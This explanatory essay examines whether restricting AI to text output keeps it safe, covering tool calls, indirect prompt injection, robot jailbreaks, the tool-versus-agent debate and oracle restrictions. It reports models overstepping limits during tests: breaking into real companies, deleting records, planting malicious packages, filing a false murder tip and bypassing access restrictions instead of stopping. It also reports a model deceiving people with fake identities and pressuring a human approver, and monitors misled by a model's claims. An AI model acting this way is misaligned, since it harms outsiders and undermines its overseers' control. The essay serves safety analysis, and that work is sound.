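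The evidence behind the thresholds is also thin. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this type had only 8 to 10 participants. Trials that small can hardly rule anything out, so a company that must act whenever it "cannot rule out" danger will often act on weak evidence. That may be sensible when the possible harm is a pandemic and the precautions only inconvenience some biologists, but it makes the safety level a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

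In the desk trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. Participants could also switch between several companies' models, as an attacker could, whereas developers usually test only their own model.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants used the models of mid-2025, and systems built specifically for biology have since become much better at the DNA work that most participants failed at. The trial also required people to do everything by hand, whereas a model connected to automated laboratory equipment would not need to teach a novice manual skills such as pipetting.

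## Text that machines execute

An ordinary text model can control a laboratory pipetting robot if a program reads the model's text and turns it into movements. Programs can also connect the model to a calendar, a web browser or a company's servers, so "text-only" describes what the model is connected to, not the model itself. Two firms can run identical copies of one model, and one may only show the text to users while the other passes it to a program that books flights.

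### One tool call, step by step

Suppose someone asks an assistant to put a dentist's appointment in their calendar for Monday 14 December at half past nine. A typical system handles the request like this:

1. The program around the model sends it the request, along with a description of each tool it may use. One description might read "create_event adds an entry to the calendar and needs a title, a date and a time".
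2. The model continues this text as it would any other. Its developers have trained it so that, when a tool would help, the likeliest continuation is a line in an agreed format:

   `{"tool": "create_event", "title": "Dentist", "date": "2026-12-14", "time": "09:30"}`

3. The program finds this line in the output, checks that it is well formed, and splits it into the name of the tool and the values.
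4. The program runs the calendar function with those values, and the entry appears.
5. The program adds the result, "event created", to the text and runs the model again. The model then writes a sentence telling the user that the appointment is in the calendar.

The model does the same thing in steps 2 and 5, and only the program treats the two strings differently.

If someone prints the line in a book or shows it in a chat window, the reader sees a few words in curly brackets, but the line doesn't create an appointment. A programmer can get the same result by deleting the few lines of code that perform steps 3 and 4.

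Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) built ToolEmu, a safety test in which a second language model simulates the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command to transfer money, the second model writes a plausible reply from a bank, and no money moves. If the agent were connected to a real bank, the same command would transfer real money. Even the safest agent tested failed in potentially harmful ways about 24% of the time, according to an automated judge.

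An agent repeats these five steps until it finishes or somebody stops it. Builders can have a person approve each command between steps 3 and 4, which brings the system close to text-only again, as in the TaskRabbit test. But if an agent makes 400 tool calls a day and each takes 20 seconds to read, the approver spends more than two hours a day reading commands, most of them dull and correct. Many products therefore ask for approval only before actions that seem risky, or let the user turn off approval requests.

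### Chat windows that already act

Many products that look like text-only chatbots also make tool calls. If you ask ChatGPT for the average of a spreadsheet column, it will often write a short program, run it on OpenAI's computers and report the number, although you see only a conversation.

When a chatbot can't run code, its users often run it themselves by copying commands from the chat window and pasting them into their own computers. Strictly speaking, the channel premise still holds, but someone who asked for a command because they couldn't write it is poorly equipped to check it.

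That check is even harder when code uses packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from a public repository with a single command. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code. On average, the share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

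An invented package name usually causes nothing worse than an error message when someone tries to install it. But a stranger can register the name and put harmful code behind it, and the same command will then install that code. The stranger has to guess which names models will invent, and models are fairly consistent. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated requests ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the risk by registering one such name with an empty, harmless package, which was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Some downloads of any package come from automated copying, so this figure overstates the number of people who followed a chatbot's advice.

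A careful reader might not notice anything wrong, because the command looks like a genuine one. Newer coding agents install packages themselves, so a person may never read the command.

Even in an ordinary chat, an image in a reply can cause information to leave the user's computer before the user has read the reply or clicked on anything. Many chat windows display an image when a reply contains its web address. To do this, the user's browser contacts the server at that address, and the address can contain words from the conversation.

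In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused the assistant to leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. A chat window that loads images from any address is therefore not strictly text-only.

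### Indirect prompt injection

The Copilot flaw depended on an email the assistant read, not on anything its user asked for. This is indirect prompt injection, and the standard source on it is *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues. Mehta and Deshkumar point out in their summary of that work that the attacker needs no direct access to the model.

The attack works because a model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page to be summarised as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow the user's instructions than the page's. But training doesn't guarantee this, so an unusual page may still override the user's instructions. An ordinary database has a firmer defence because programmers can send it commands and data separately, and it will never run the data.

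In one demonstration, Greshake and colleagues used hidden text on a web page to make Bing's chatbot try to extract its user's real name. The chatbot could only write to the user, who could decline to answer, whereas an agent with access to the user's email could look for the name there. Injection is possible in both cases, but it can do more harm through the agent, which supports the comparative version of the argument.

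Anthropic measured this risk in August 2025, before letting customers try an agent that operates the Chrome browser. It ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% of the time with them. In one case, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the unprotected agent deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. That November, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with stronger protections. The fall from 23.6% to about 1% probably reflects real progress, but it is only a rough measure because the tests were not identical.

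A low rate per attempt can still leave an attacker with good odds. In a public competition in 2025, people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, some by direct request and others through hidden instructions. A little over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt had an independent chance s of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

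1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

which for s = 0.033 and n = 50 is about 81%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some agents are harder to fool than others. But the organisers did find that most agents broke a rule within 10 to 100 attempts. An attacker can also make one attempt against many people. If a hidden instruction works on one visit in 100 and 50,000 agents read the page, it works 500 times.

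Published defences have often looked better than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 of them against attackers who knew about each defence and adapted to it. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

The more services an agent can reach, the more strangers can send it text. Mehta and Deshkumar give the example of an agent that hires people. It might read instructions hidden in a job listing, a worker's profile or the results a worker sends back. They found no such case in their data and list it as a theoretical threat.

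### Robots

Google DeepMind built a robot that took orders from a language model, and it worked fairly well. Noah Smith wrote the same year that only a very silly robot would take such orders.

The robot's model, RT-2, treats movement as another language. At each step, eight numbers describe what the arm should do: whether to stop, how far to move in each of three directions, how far to turn around each of three axes, and how wide to open the gripper. The engineers divided each range of movement into 256 levels and gave each level a token. They then trained a model that already knew a great deal of text and many images to produce these tokens as well. Its output for one step might be

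`0 128 140 97 128 128 131 255`

A controller converts each number back into a movement. If the range in one direction runs from −5 to +5 cm, level k means

−5 + 10k/255 cm,

so 128 means almost no movement, 140 means half a centimetre one way, and 97 means 1.2 cm the other way. (The string and the range are invented.) On a screen, the line is just eight numbers.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks in situations its robot training had not covered, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. Its web training seems to have carried over to controlling the arm. The largest version produced one to three lines of commands per second, far too fast for a person to approve each one. Many later robot models use a separate component for fine movements that doesn't output them as tokens, but a language model often still interprets the instruction and plans the task.

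Ordinary chat models can direct robots too, by issuing higher-level commands such as "drive to this point". Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical jobs, had several chat models control a robot vacuum cleaner for *Butter-Bench* (2025), a set of household tasks such as delivering butter to somebody who asked for it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people operating the same robot. These results are for models from autumn 2025, and later ones may well do better.

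Safeguards that stop a chatbot from writing something harmful don't necessarily stop a language model from directing a robot to do something harmful. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey and colleagues used text alone to get three robotic systems, including a commercial robot dog, to attempt harmful actions that the language models controlling them were supposed to refuse. Their method succeeded in every case they tried.

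### Break-ins during tests

The most serious known cases of models acting on real systems against their operators' wishes came in 2026, during tests of hacking ability. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations.

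The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, Anthropic described all four:

| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
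| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated outside accounts, and stopped when it concluded that they were real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. |

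All four incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, during which the models alternated between written reasoning and tool calls, with no human turns in between.

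Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The models could then have written the same commands without reaching anybody's systems. This is a clear illustration of the comparative version of the argument. A defender of the strong version can also point out that none of these systems was text-only.

The people in charge wrongly thought that the models were cut off from the internet. The prompt included a statement that there was no internet access, but the network settings allowed it. The persistence premise is usually about whether companies will choose to connect a useful system to the world, whereas in this case nobody chose to.

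Anthropic's explanation of the models' behaviour also changed. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

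In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in such tests about 30% of the time. Before misbehaving, the newer models always wrote that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results may not predict what they would do on a real network.

Anthropic also checked whether its automated monitors would have caught the original incidents. One kind, which can block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. Another, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statements that nothing was real. Replacing a human reader with a program therefore doesn't solve the problem with the reader premise, since text can mislead programs too.

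### The British test, and other companies

Mythos 5 was involved in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

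CNN's Liu and Gold reported that the model used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code. AISI also said that, for the first time in its testing, a model had used social engineering to pressure a human approver. Requiring a person's approval is the usual way to make an agent safer. This relies on the reader premise, because the approver has to refuse bad requests even when the system making them argues for approval. Few people in the persuasion experiments had to do that, although Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did.

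Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. With four developers affected, the problem can't be due to one company's training alone. It may still be specific to this kind of test, since the developers had given the models hacking exercises, often with the usual safeguards switched off.

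In September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, this one unrelated to hacking exercises. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a group called Nightingale Collective had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki. The agents were working on a web research task and used the site as a message board. Each post was plain text on a public page, intended for other agents, which could act on it.

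### Two sentences to the Philadelphia police

An incident on 18 July shows how little text it takes. The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Filling in a tip form is an obvious task for a visitor to that site.

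IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

On the police site, these sentences were a witness statement about a real killing, and anyone who read it there would have had no way to know that a program had written it as an exercise. If a user had asked a chatbot for a sample tip, the same sentences would have been harmless fiction, because the user would have known that nobody had seen anything. This was an accident in the sense used by Amodei and colleagues. Nobody had to be persuaded or tricked, and the model needed no aim beyond its task.

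The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never forwarded to the police, who found it in the site's records. If it had included a name and phone number, it might have passed for genuine. Detectives could then have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or taken more interest in an innocent person who matched the description.

The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model had sent it. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, emphasized this delay. The police department said in its statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers", and that technology companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

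### Minor accidents or fraudulent use

The tip was one of several cases Anthropic published on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

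Anthropic wrote that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the four break-ins. It called the break-ins serious, but said that the models had pursued only the assigned exercise, had not coordinated with other agents and had never tried to hide what they did. That last finding does not cover the AISI test, where the model deceived people about who it was.

The White House described the October cases more harshly, as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The two descriptions are compatible, because Anthropic was describing the damage and the White House was describing what the model had done to cause it. A person who filed a false murder tip as an exercise would still have been in trouble, even though the tip caused little damage.

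Others suspected the companies of exaggerating. In *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Constellation Research asked whether the July disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins wouldn't have happened without prompting. That point is fair for exercises in which the models' task was to hack something, but it doesn't explain the police tip, since nobody had asked Haiku 4.5 to attack or deceive anyone. A company seeking flattering publicity would also be unlikely to choose a story about a fake witness.

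After reports that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne said that Britain could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test the most advanced models first. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the four break-ins independently, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

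Outside scrutiny matters because the people affected may not know anything has happened. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for more than eleven weeks without knowing where it came from. The number of known cases therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly companies search their logs, and Anthropic's first search missed one of the four break-ins.

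## Why chat systems did not stay text-only

Claude Haiku 4.5 could file a false murder tip because Anthropic had given it a way to use web pages. At its release in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could at most have drafted the tip for someone to read. The persistence premise is the prediction that a text-only system will stay text-only once it is useful. People were arguing about it ten years before ChatGPT.

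### The tool AI debate

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, criticised Yudkowsky's institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

Tools and agents both first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given their data. A tool then displays and explains that action, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky observed that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out. He thought they could do the same with an artificial general intelligence, by writing instructions to communicate the action instead of instructions to execute it. He also distinguished tools from the oracles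 people were discussing at the time, which he understood as agents locked in a box. He saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because it would have no aims of its own.

Karnofsky allowed a tool to take a few safe, predetermined actions to collect data, such as querying Google. He also expected people to drop some steps of human review once they had proved reliable. One objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power. Karnofsky answered that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, so he never claimed that tools would remain tools without intervention.

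Yudkowsky replied later that year that a great deal of software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust the fuel mix without the driver's input, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overestimate how much software gives advice because they mostly notice the software they interact with. He also doubted that displaying a plan is the easy part. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have to take the answer on faith because they can't check how the protein will fold.

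His examples show that people automate a step once they trust it. The examples are weaker evidence about a general intelligence, because a fuel controller can change only the fuel mix and engineers can test it thoroughly.

Readers discussed the same point below a repost of Karnofsky's argument, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. One predicted that "tools won't remain mere tools for long". Another replied that people don't build everything they could, and gave the example of the cobalt bomb, which nobody seems to have made. But this reader conceded that such a bomb needs massive infrastructure and political will, while an agent might need only know-how once computers were powerful enough.

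For a while, Karnofsky's forecast looked like the better one. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT had surprisingly general abilities, and they only displayed text.

### Branwen's two claims

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the fullest argument that AI would not stay text-only. Its first claim is economic. An AI that does a job is worth more to people than one that explains how to do it. Requiring a person to approve each action also slows the system down, and this matters more as the AI improves.

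Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a refund and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. Removing the clerk would save a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes 1.09 minutes, and the clerk accounts for nearly all of it. Removing the clerk would now make the process about 12 times faster. In general, if approval takes a share h of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster, then

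overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to find bottlenecks in computers. It measures only speed, so a clerk who catches one expensive mistake a week may still be worth keeping.

Branwen's second claim is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses what to look up, how long to think and which examples to learn from should outperform one that learns from whatever data it is given. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and trying moves that were not in the human games.

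Branwen adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so its options A include all of a tool's options T. If V is the value of an outcome, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T.

If the agent learns when not to act, its best result is at least as good as the tool's. Armstrong had applied the same reasoning to the worst result when he called oracles "strictly safer."

The second claim is less damaging to the persistence premise than it looks, because Branwen uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which words in a sentence to focus on and the experiments a program runs in simulation during training. A model can do both and still show its users only text.

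Branwen also concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow agents down or stop people from adopting them, although "the pressure will always be there".

### From reading web pages to moving robot arms

The early connections mostly let models read. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search Bing, follow links and quote what they found. (Researchers at Facebook had published a similar system about six months earlier.) The WebGPT models could not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. They thought the burden of proving web access safe should grow with a model's capabilities.

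Plugins arrived on 23 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, and gave the model some influence over purchases and accounts. *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023) describes one that could order groceries and another that worked with Gmail and Google Sheets. OpenAI was stricter with the two plugins it ran itself. Its browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter had no internet connection.

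A week later, a developer known as Significant Gravitas announced Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal the user set (DirectIndustry (2023) reproduces the announcement). It could search the web, save files and choose its own next step. According to the project page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the program asked the user to approve each command by default. But typing `y -5` approved the next five, and a "continuous mode" needed no approval. The page explained how to turn on this mode and warned that it was "potentially dangerous".

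On 22 October 2024, Anthropic (2024) released a test version of Claude that could look at a screen, move the cursor and type. Developers no longer had to build a separate connection for each program, so the model could in principle affect anything a person can change with a mouse and keyboard. *Developing a computer use model* reports that it at first scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of computer tasks on which people generally score 70% to 75%. Anthropic had kept the model off the internet while training it to use computers, and steered it away from posting on social media, registering web addresses and interacting with government websites. Two years later, Claude models took unintended actions on government websites during Anthropic's tests and internal work.

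The following month, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, the standard that RentAHuman later used to let agents hire people. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) said that even the best models were "constrained by their isolation from data", and announced ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and databases. An assistant could now reach a firm's documents, messages and code without custom work for each one.

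In July 2025, OpenAI combined these abilities in a general-purpose agent with its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), say the agent can fill out forms, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a tool for running code with "limited network access". OpenAI had ruled out both form-filling and network access for code in its own plugins 28 months earlier. As a safeguard, the agent asks permission before any action with consequences, The Decoder reported.

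By March 2026, subscribers could have Claude click and scroll on their computers and could assign it tasks from their phones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026). The Model Hardware Standard followed on 27 August. Forlini (2026) called it Anthropic's first foray into physical AI. It lets agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and the machines that pipette liquids. Anthropic reports that Carnegie Mellon researchers used it to run one type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Genentech's scientists still had to explain to Claude that some errors came from foam in the samples, not the software.

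Anthropic has so far limited access to selected laboratories and manufacturers, but it plans to make the standard open source.

### Do tools make the answers better?

Testing Branwen's second claim requires the same model to take the same test with and without tools. The WebGPT results don't qualify. Its best model gave true answers to 75% of questions designed to invite popular misconceptions, and it beat GPT-3, but it had also had extra training on human feedback. ChatGPT agent scored 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. That was nearly double its predecessors' scores, according to Gülen (2025), in *This is how ChatGPT becomes an agent that can take action*, but they were different models. OpenAI and Google published several cleaner comparisons in 2025:

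| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find online | 0.6% | 1.9% |

Tools helped every time, but by very different amounts. Running code removed more than nine tenths of o4-mini's errors, while browsing barely helped GPT-4o. Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained to browse, scored 51.5% on the same BrowseComp questions. It was a different model, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but it suggests that a tool helps a model much more if the model has been trained to use it, which fits Branwen's argument well.

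However, all the tools in the table either fetched information or ran code. None of the gains required a model to send an email, buy anything or change a stranger's files. Karnofsky's tool, with its few safe actions for collecting data, could have achieved most of these gains. Such a system isn't strictly text-only, because a program acts on its search queries, but it can do far less than an agent that can spend money. Anthropic similarly described screen control in 2024 as mainly a way for models to apply skills they already had.

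The argument that an AI must be a full agent to give better answers remains weak. Training may need a lot of trial and error, but much of that can happen in simulations, as it did for AlphaGo.

### What people use and pay for

The economic claim has better support. In February 2026, Anthropic put the annualised revenue of Claude Code, its programming agent, at more than $2.5 billion, out of about $14 billion for the whole company. Agents also take on longer jobs than they used to. METR measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds in 50% of attempts. The estimate was a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the second figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. If a person had to carry out every step of a 14-hour job by hand, most of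 the saving would disappear.

Published usage data don't directly measure how much use is agentic. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in 77% of business use through its programming interface, businesses handed over whole tasks with little back-and-forth. That figure includes tasks that need no tools, such as translating a document. For ordinary chat, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 49% of messages as asking for information or advice and 40% as asking for a piece of work, most often writing. Only about 4% concerned programming, the field where agents are most established.

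Many people still use chatbots much as Karnofsky imagined, and they may be content to. OpenAI eventually retired plugins, which suggests that ordering groceries from a chat window had limited appeal. But most of these users have tools available whether they want them or not. Someone who only asks for recipes may be using a system that can also run code and browse the web.

Karnofsky's forecast about review also fits how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, which is less tedious, but an interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action.

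### Restrictions that have lasted

Some rules do keep software in an advisory role. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain medical software from regulation as a device if it only makes recommendations to health professionals and lets them review the basis for each one. A developer whose product would treat patients directly has to satisfy the regulator first, so limiting the product to advice can save money. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with some exceptions.

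SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision, which is close to the text-only argument. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The judges considered how people used the output, so a company can't avoid the European rule on automated decisions just by showing a number to someone who always follows it.

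These rules cover particular uses and haven't stopped anyone from selling general-purpose agents. Restrictions developers set for themselves haven't lasted as well, as the history of web forms shows. Relaxing them may be reasonable where safeguards improved, but the developer alone decided when they had improved enough.

### Demand, competition or the lack of a rule

OpenAI wrote that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. Auto-GPT supports this, since its developer needed only paid access to GPT-4 and some code. If demand was the main cause, one company holding back would have made little difference, because customers would have connected the model to other software themselves. The remedy would then be to make text-only products good enough for most purposes, or to hold whoever connects a model responsible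 for what the model does.

Competition better explains why the largest companies made agents a standard feature so quickly. Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol* cites reports that OpenAI adopted a standard from its rival Anthropic in March 2025 and that Google followed in April. Vinge had expected this kind of pressure in 1993. But adopting a shared standard doesn't prove competition, since cooperating firms do it too. Anthropic also said it released screen control early to find the safety problems while models were still fairly weak, though a company in a race would have good reason to say the same. To the extent that competition was the cause, voluntary pledges are unlikely to last, and a limit would have to bind all the competitors at once.

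Demand and competition drove the move to agents, and no country with a leading AI developer required chatbots to stay text-only. There is therefore no comparison to show whether such a law would have worked. The medical exemption suggests that a rule can hold where one regulator controls access to a market. General-purpose agents are harder to control because anyone can download an open model and write a loop that turns it into an agent. Rules for the services where actions take effect, such as banks, package repositories and laboratory suppliers, would apply to those agents too.

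## Restricting what a system may answer

Rules for banks and laboratory suppliers limit what happens after a model has produced its text. Builders can also limit the text itself. A chatbot that may write anything can flatter a lonely user or draft a fraudulent email, whereas a machine that can only answer "yes" or "no" can do neither. The comparative version of the argument is strongest for systems restricted in this way, because the restrictions remove many of the ways a text-only system can still do harm. They also make the system less useful, and some harms remain possible under all of them.

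### The controls proposed in 2012

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracles collected many of these restrictions. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay list five: physical security, no control over machinery, very short answers, a simulated world around the oracle, and a reset after every question.

Locking the oracle in a guarded room and giving it no control over pumps or valves can make text its only channel to the outside world, but doesn't restrict its answers. The 2012 paper warned that an advanced oracle could offer its operators a world free of poverty, war and disease, and that "genuine altruism is no defence against this". An engineer who would refuse a bribe might still release an oracle that promised to cure sick children.

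Developers began isolating their models again in autumn 2026, after the models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October. The next month, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now ran without live internet access. These limits protect outsiders while a company trains or tests a model, but customers can still connect the released model to the web.

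A reset returns the oracle to the same starting state after each question, so it can't study its operators for months and build up to a request. But the operators still remember its earlier answers. If the company changed its filters yesterday on the oracle's advice and today's question mentions the new filters, a fresh copy can work out what the earlier one recommended. Copies with the same aims might also arrive at the same plan separately. Chatbots come close to this restriction when each conversation starts from the same network, but memory features weaken it by carrying information from one conversation to the next.

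Operators can use a simulated world to see what the oracle would do if it had more freedom. This works only if the oracle behaves there as it would in the real world, which is doubtful now that some models recognise tests.

Operators can also limit the oracle to a narrow subject, which works best if they restrict what it learns as well as what they ask. A system trained only on water chemistry would have learned too little about people to manipulate them, but a general model that answers only questions about chlorine has still learned how engineers think. Neither restriction prevents a dangerous mistake about chlorine. Sarma and Hay add that a flaw in a narrow system may be harmless until a larger system uses the narrow one and exploits the flaw.

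The company would be safer still if it asked only questions whose answers it could test and undo. If the oracle recommends less chlorine, the engineers can try this in one tank, measure the bacteria and raise the dose again if needed. They would catch most bad advice before it harmed anyone. A one-day test would miss slow damage, though, such as a change in the water that gradually releases lead from old pipes. And the company couldn't ask about its largest decisions, such as where to build a reservoir, because it can't easily reverse them.

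### How much fits in a short answer

The most drastic restriction is on length. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and 20 of them can form

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

different messages. A reply of 300 words can form vastly more. If each word carries about 10 bits, as if the writer chose each time among roughly 1,000 equally likely words, the reply carries 3,000 bits and can be any of

2³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰³

messages. Ten bits per word is a rough assumption, but halving it would still leave more than 10⁴⁵¹. By the same measure, 20 yes-or-no answers carry about as much as two words.

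The number of possible messages matters if a system searches for a harmful one. Suppose one message in a million would lead the operators to do something disastrous, and they permit m messages without knowing which are dangerous. The chance that they have permitted at least one dangerous message is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵐ.

If each possible message independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, the chance that a list contains at least one harmful message is about 0.003% for 32 messages, 65% for 1,048,576, and practically 100% for 10⁹⁰³. An oracle that always finds the worst message available is therefore much safer with a short list. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one.

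Limiting an answer to a few bits also leaves little room for hidden messages or persuasion, because a concealed program, a note to another AI and an argument all take up space. But when researchers held the persuasive model to human length and speed, it still matched expert debaters with replies of roughly 54 words, or 540 bits, so a limit must be much tighter to prevent persuasion.

Even a system that can answer only "yes" or "no" can cause harm. Suppose the plant's manager asks whether it is safe to switch off disinfection for a day of maintenance. A false "yes" could make thousands of people ill, and it takes only one bit because the question already describes the plant and the plan. The calculation above doesn't apply because "yes" and "no" are not random messages. One of the two permitted answers is wrong, and therefore dangerous.

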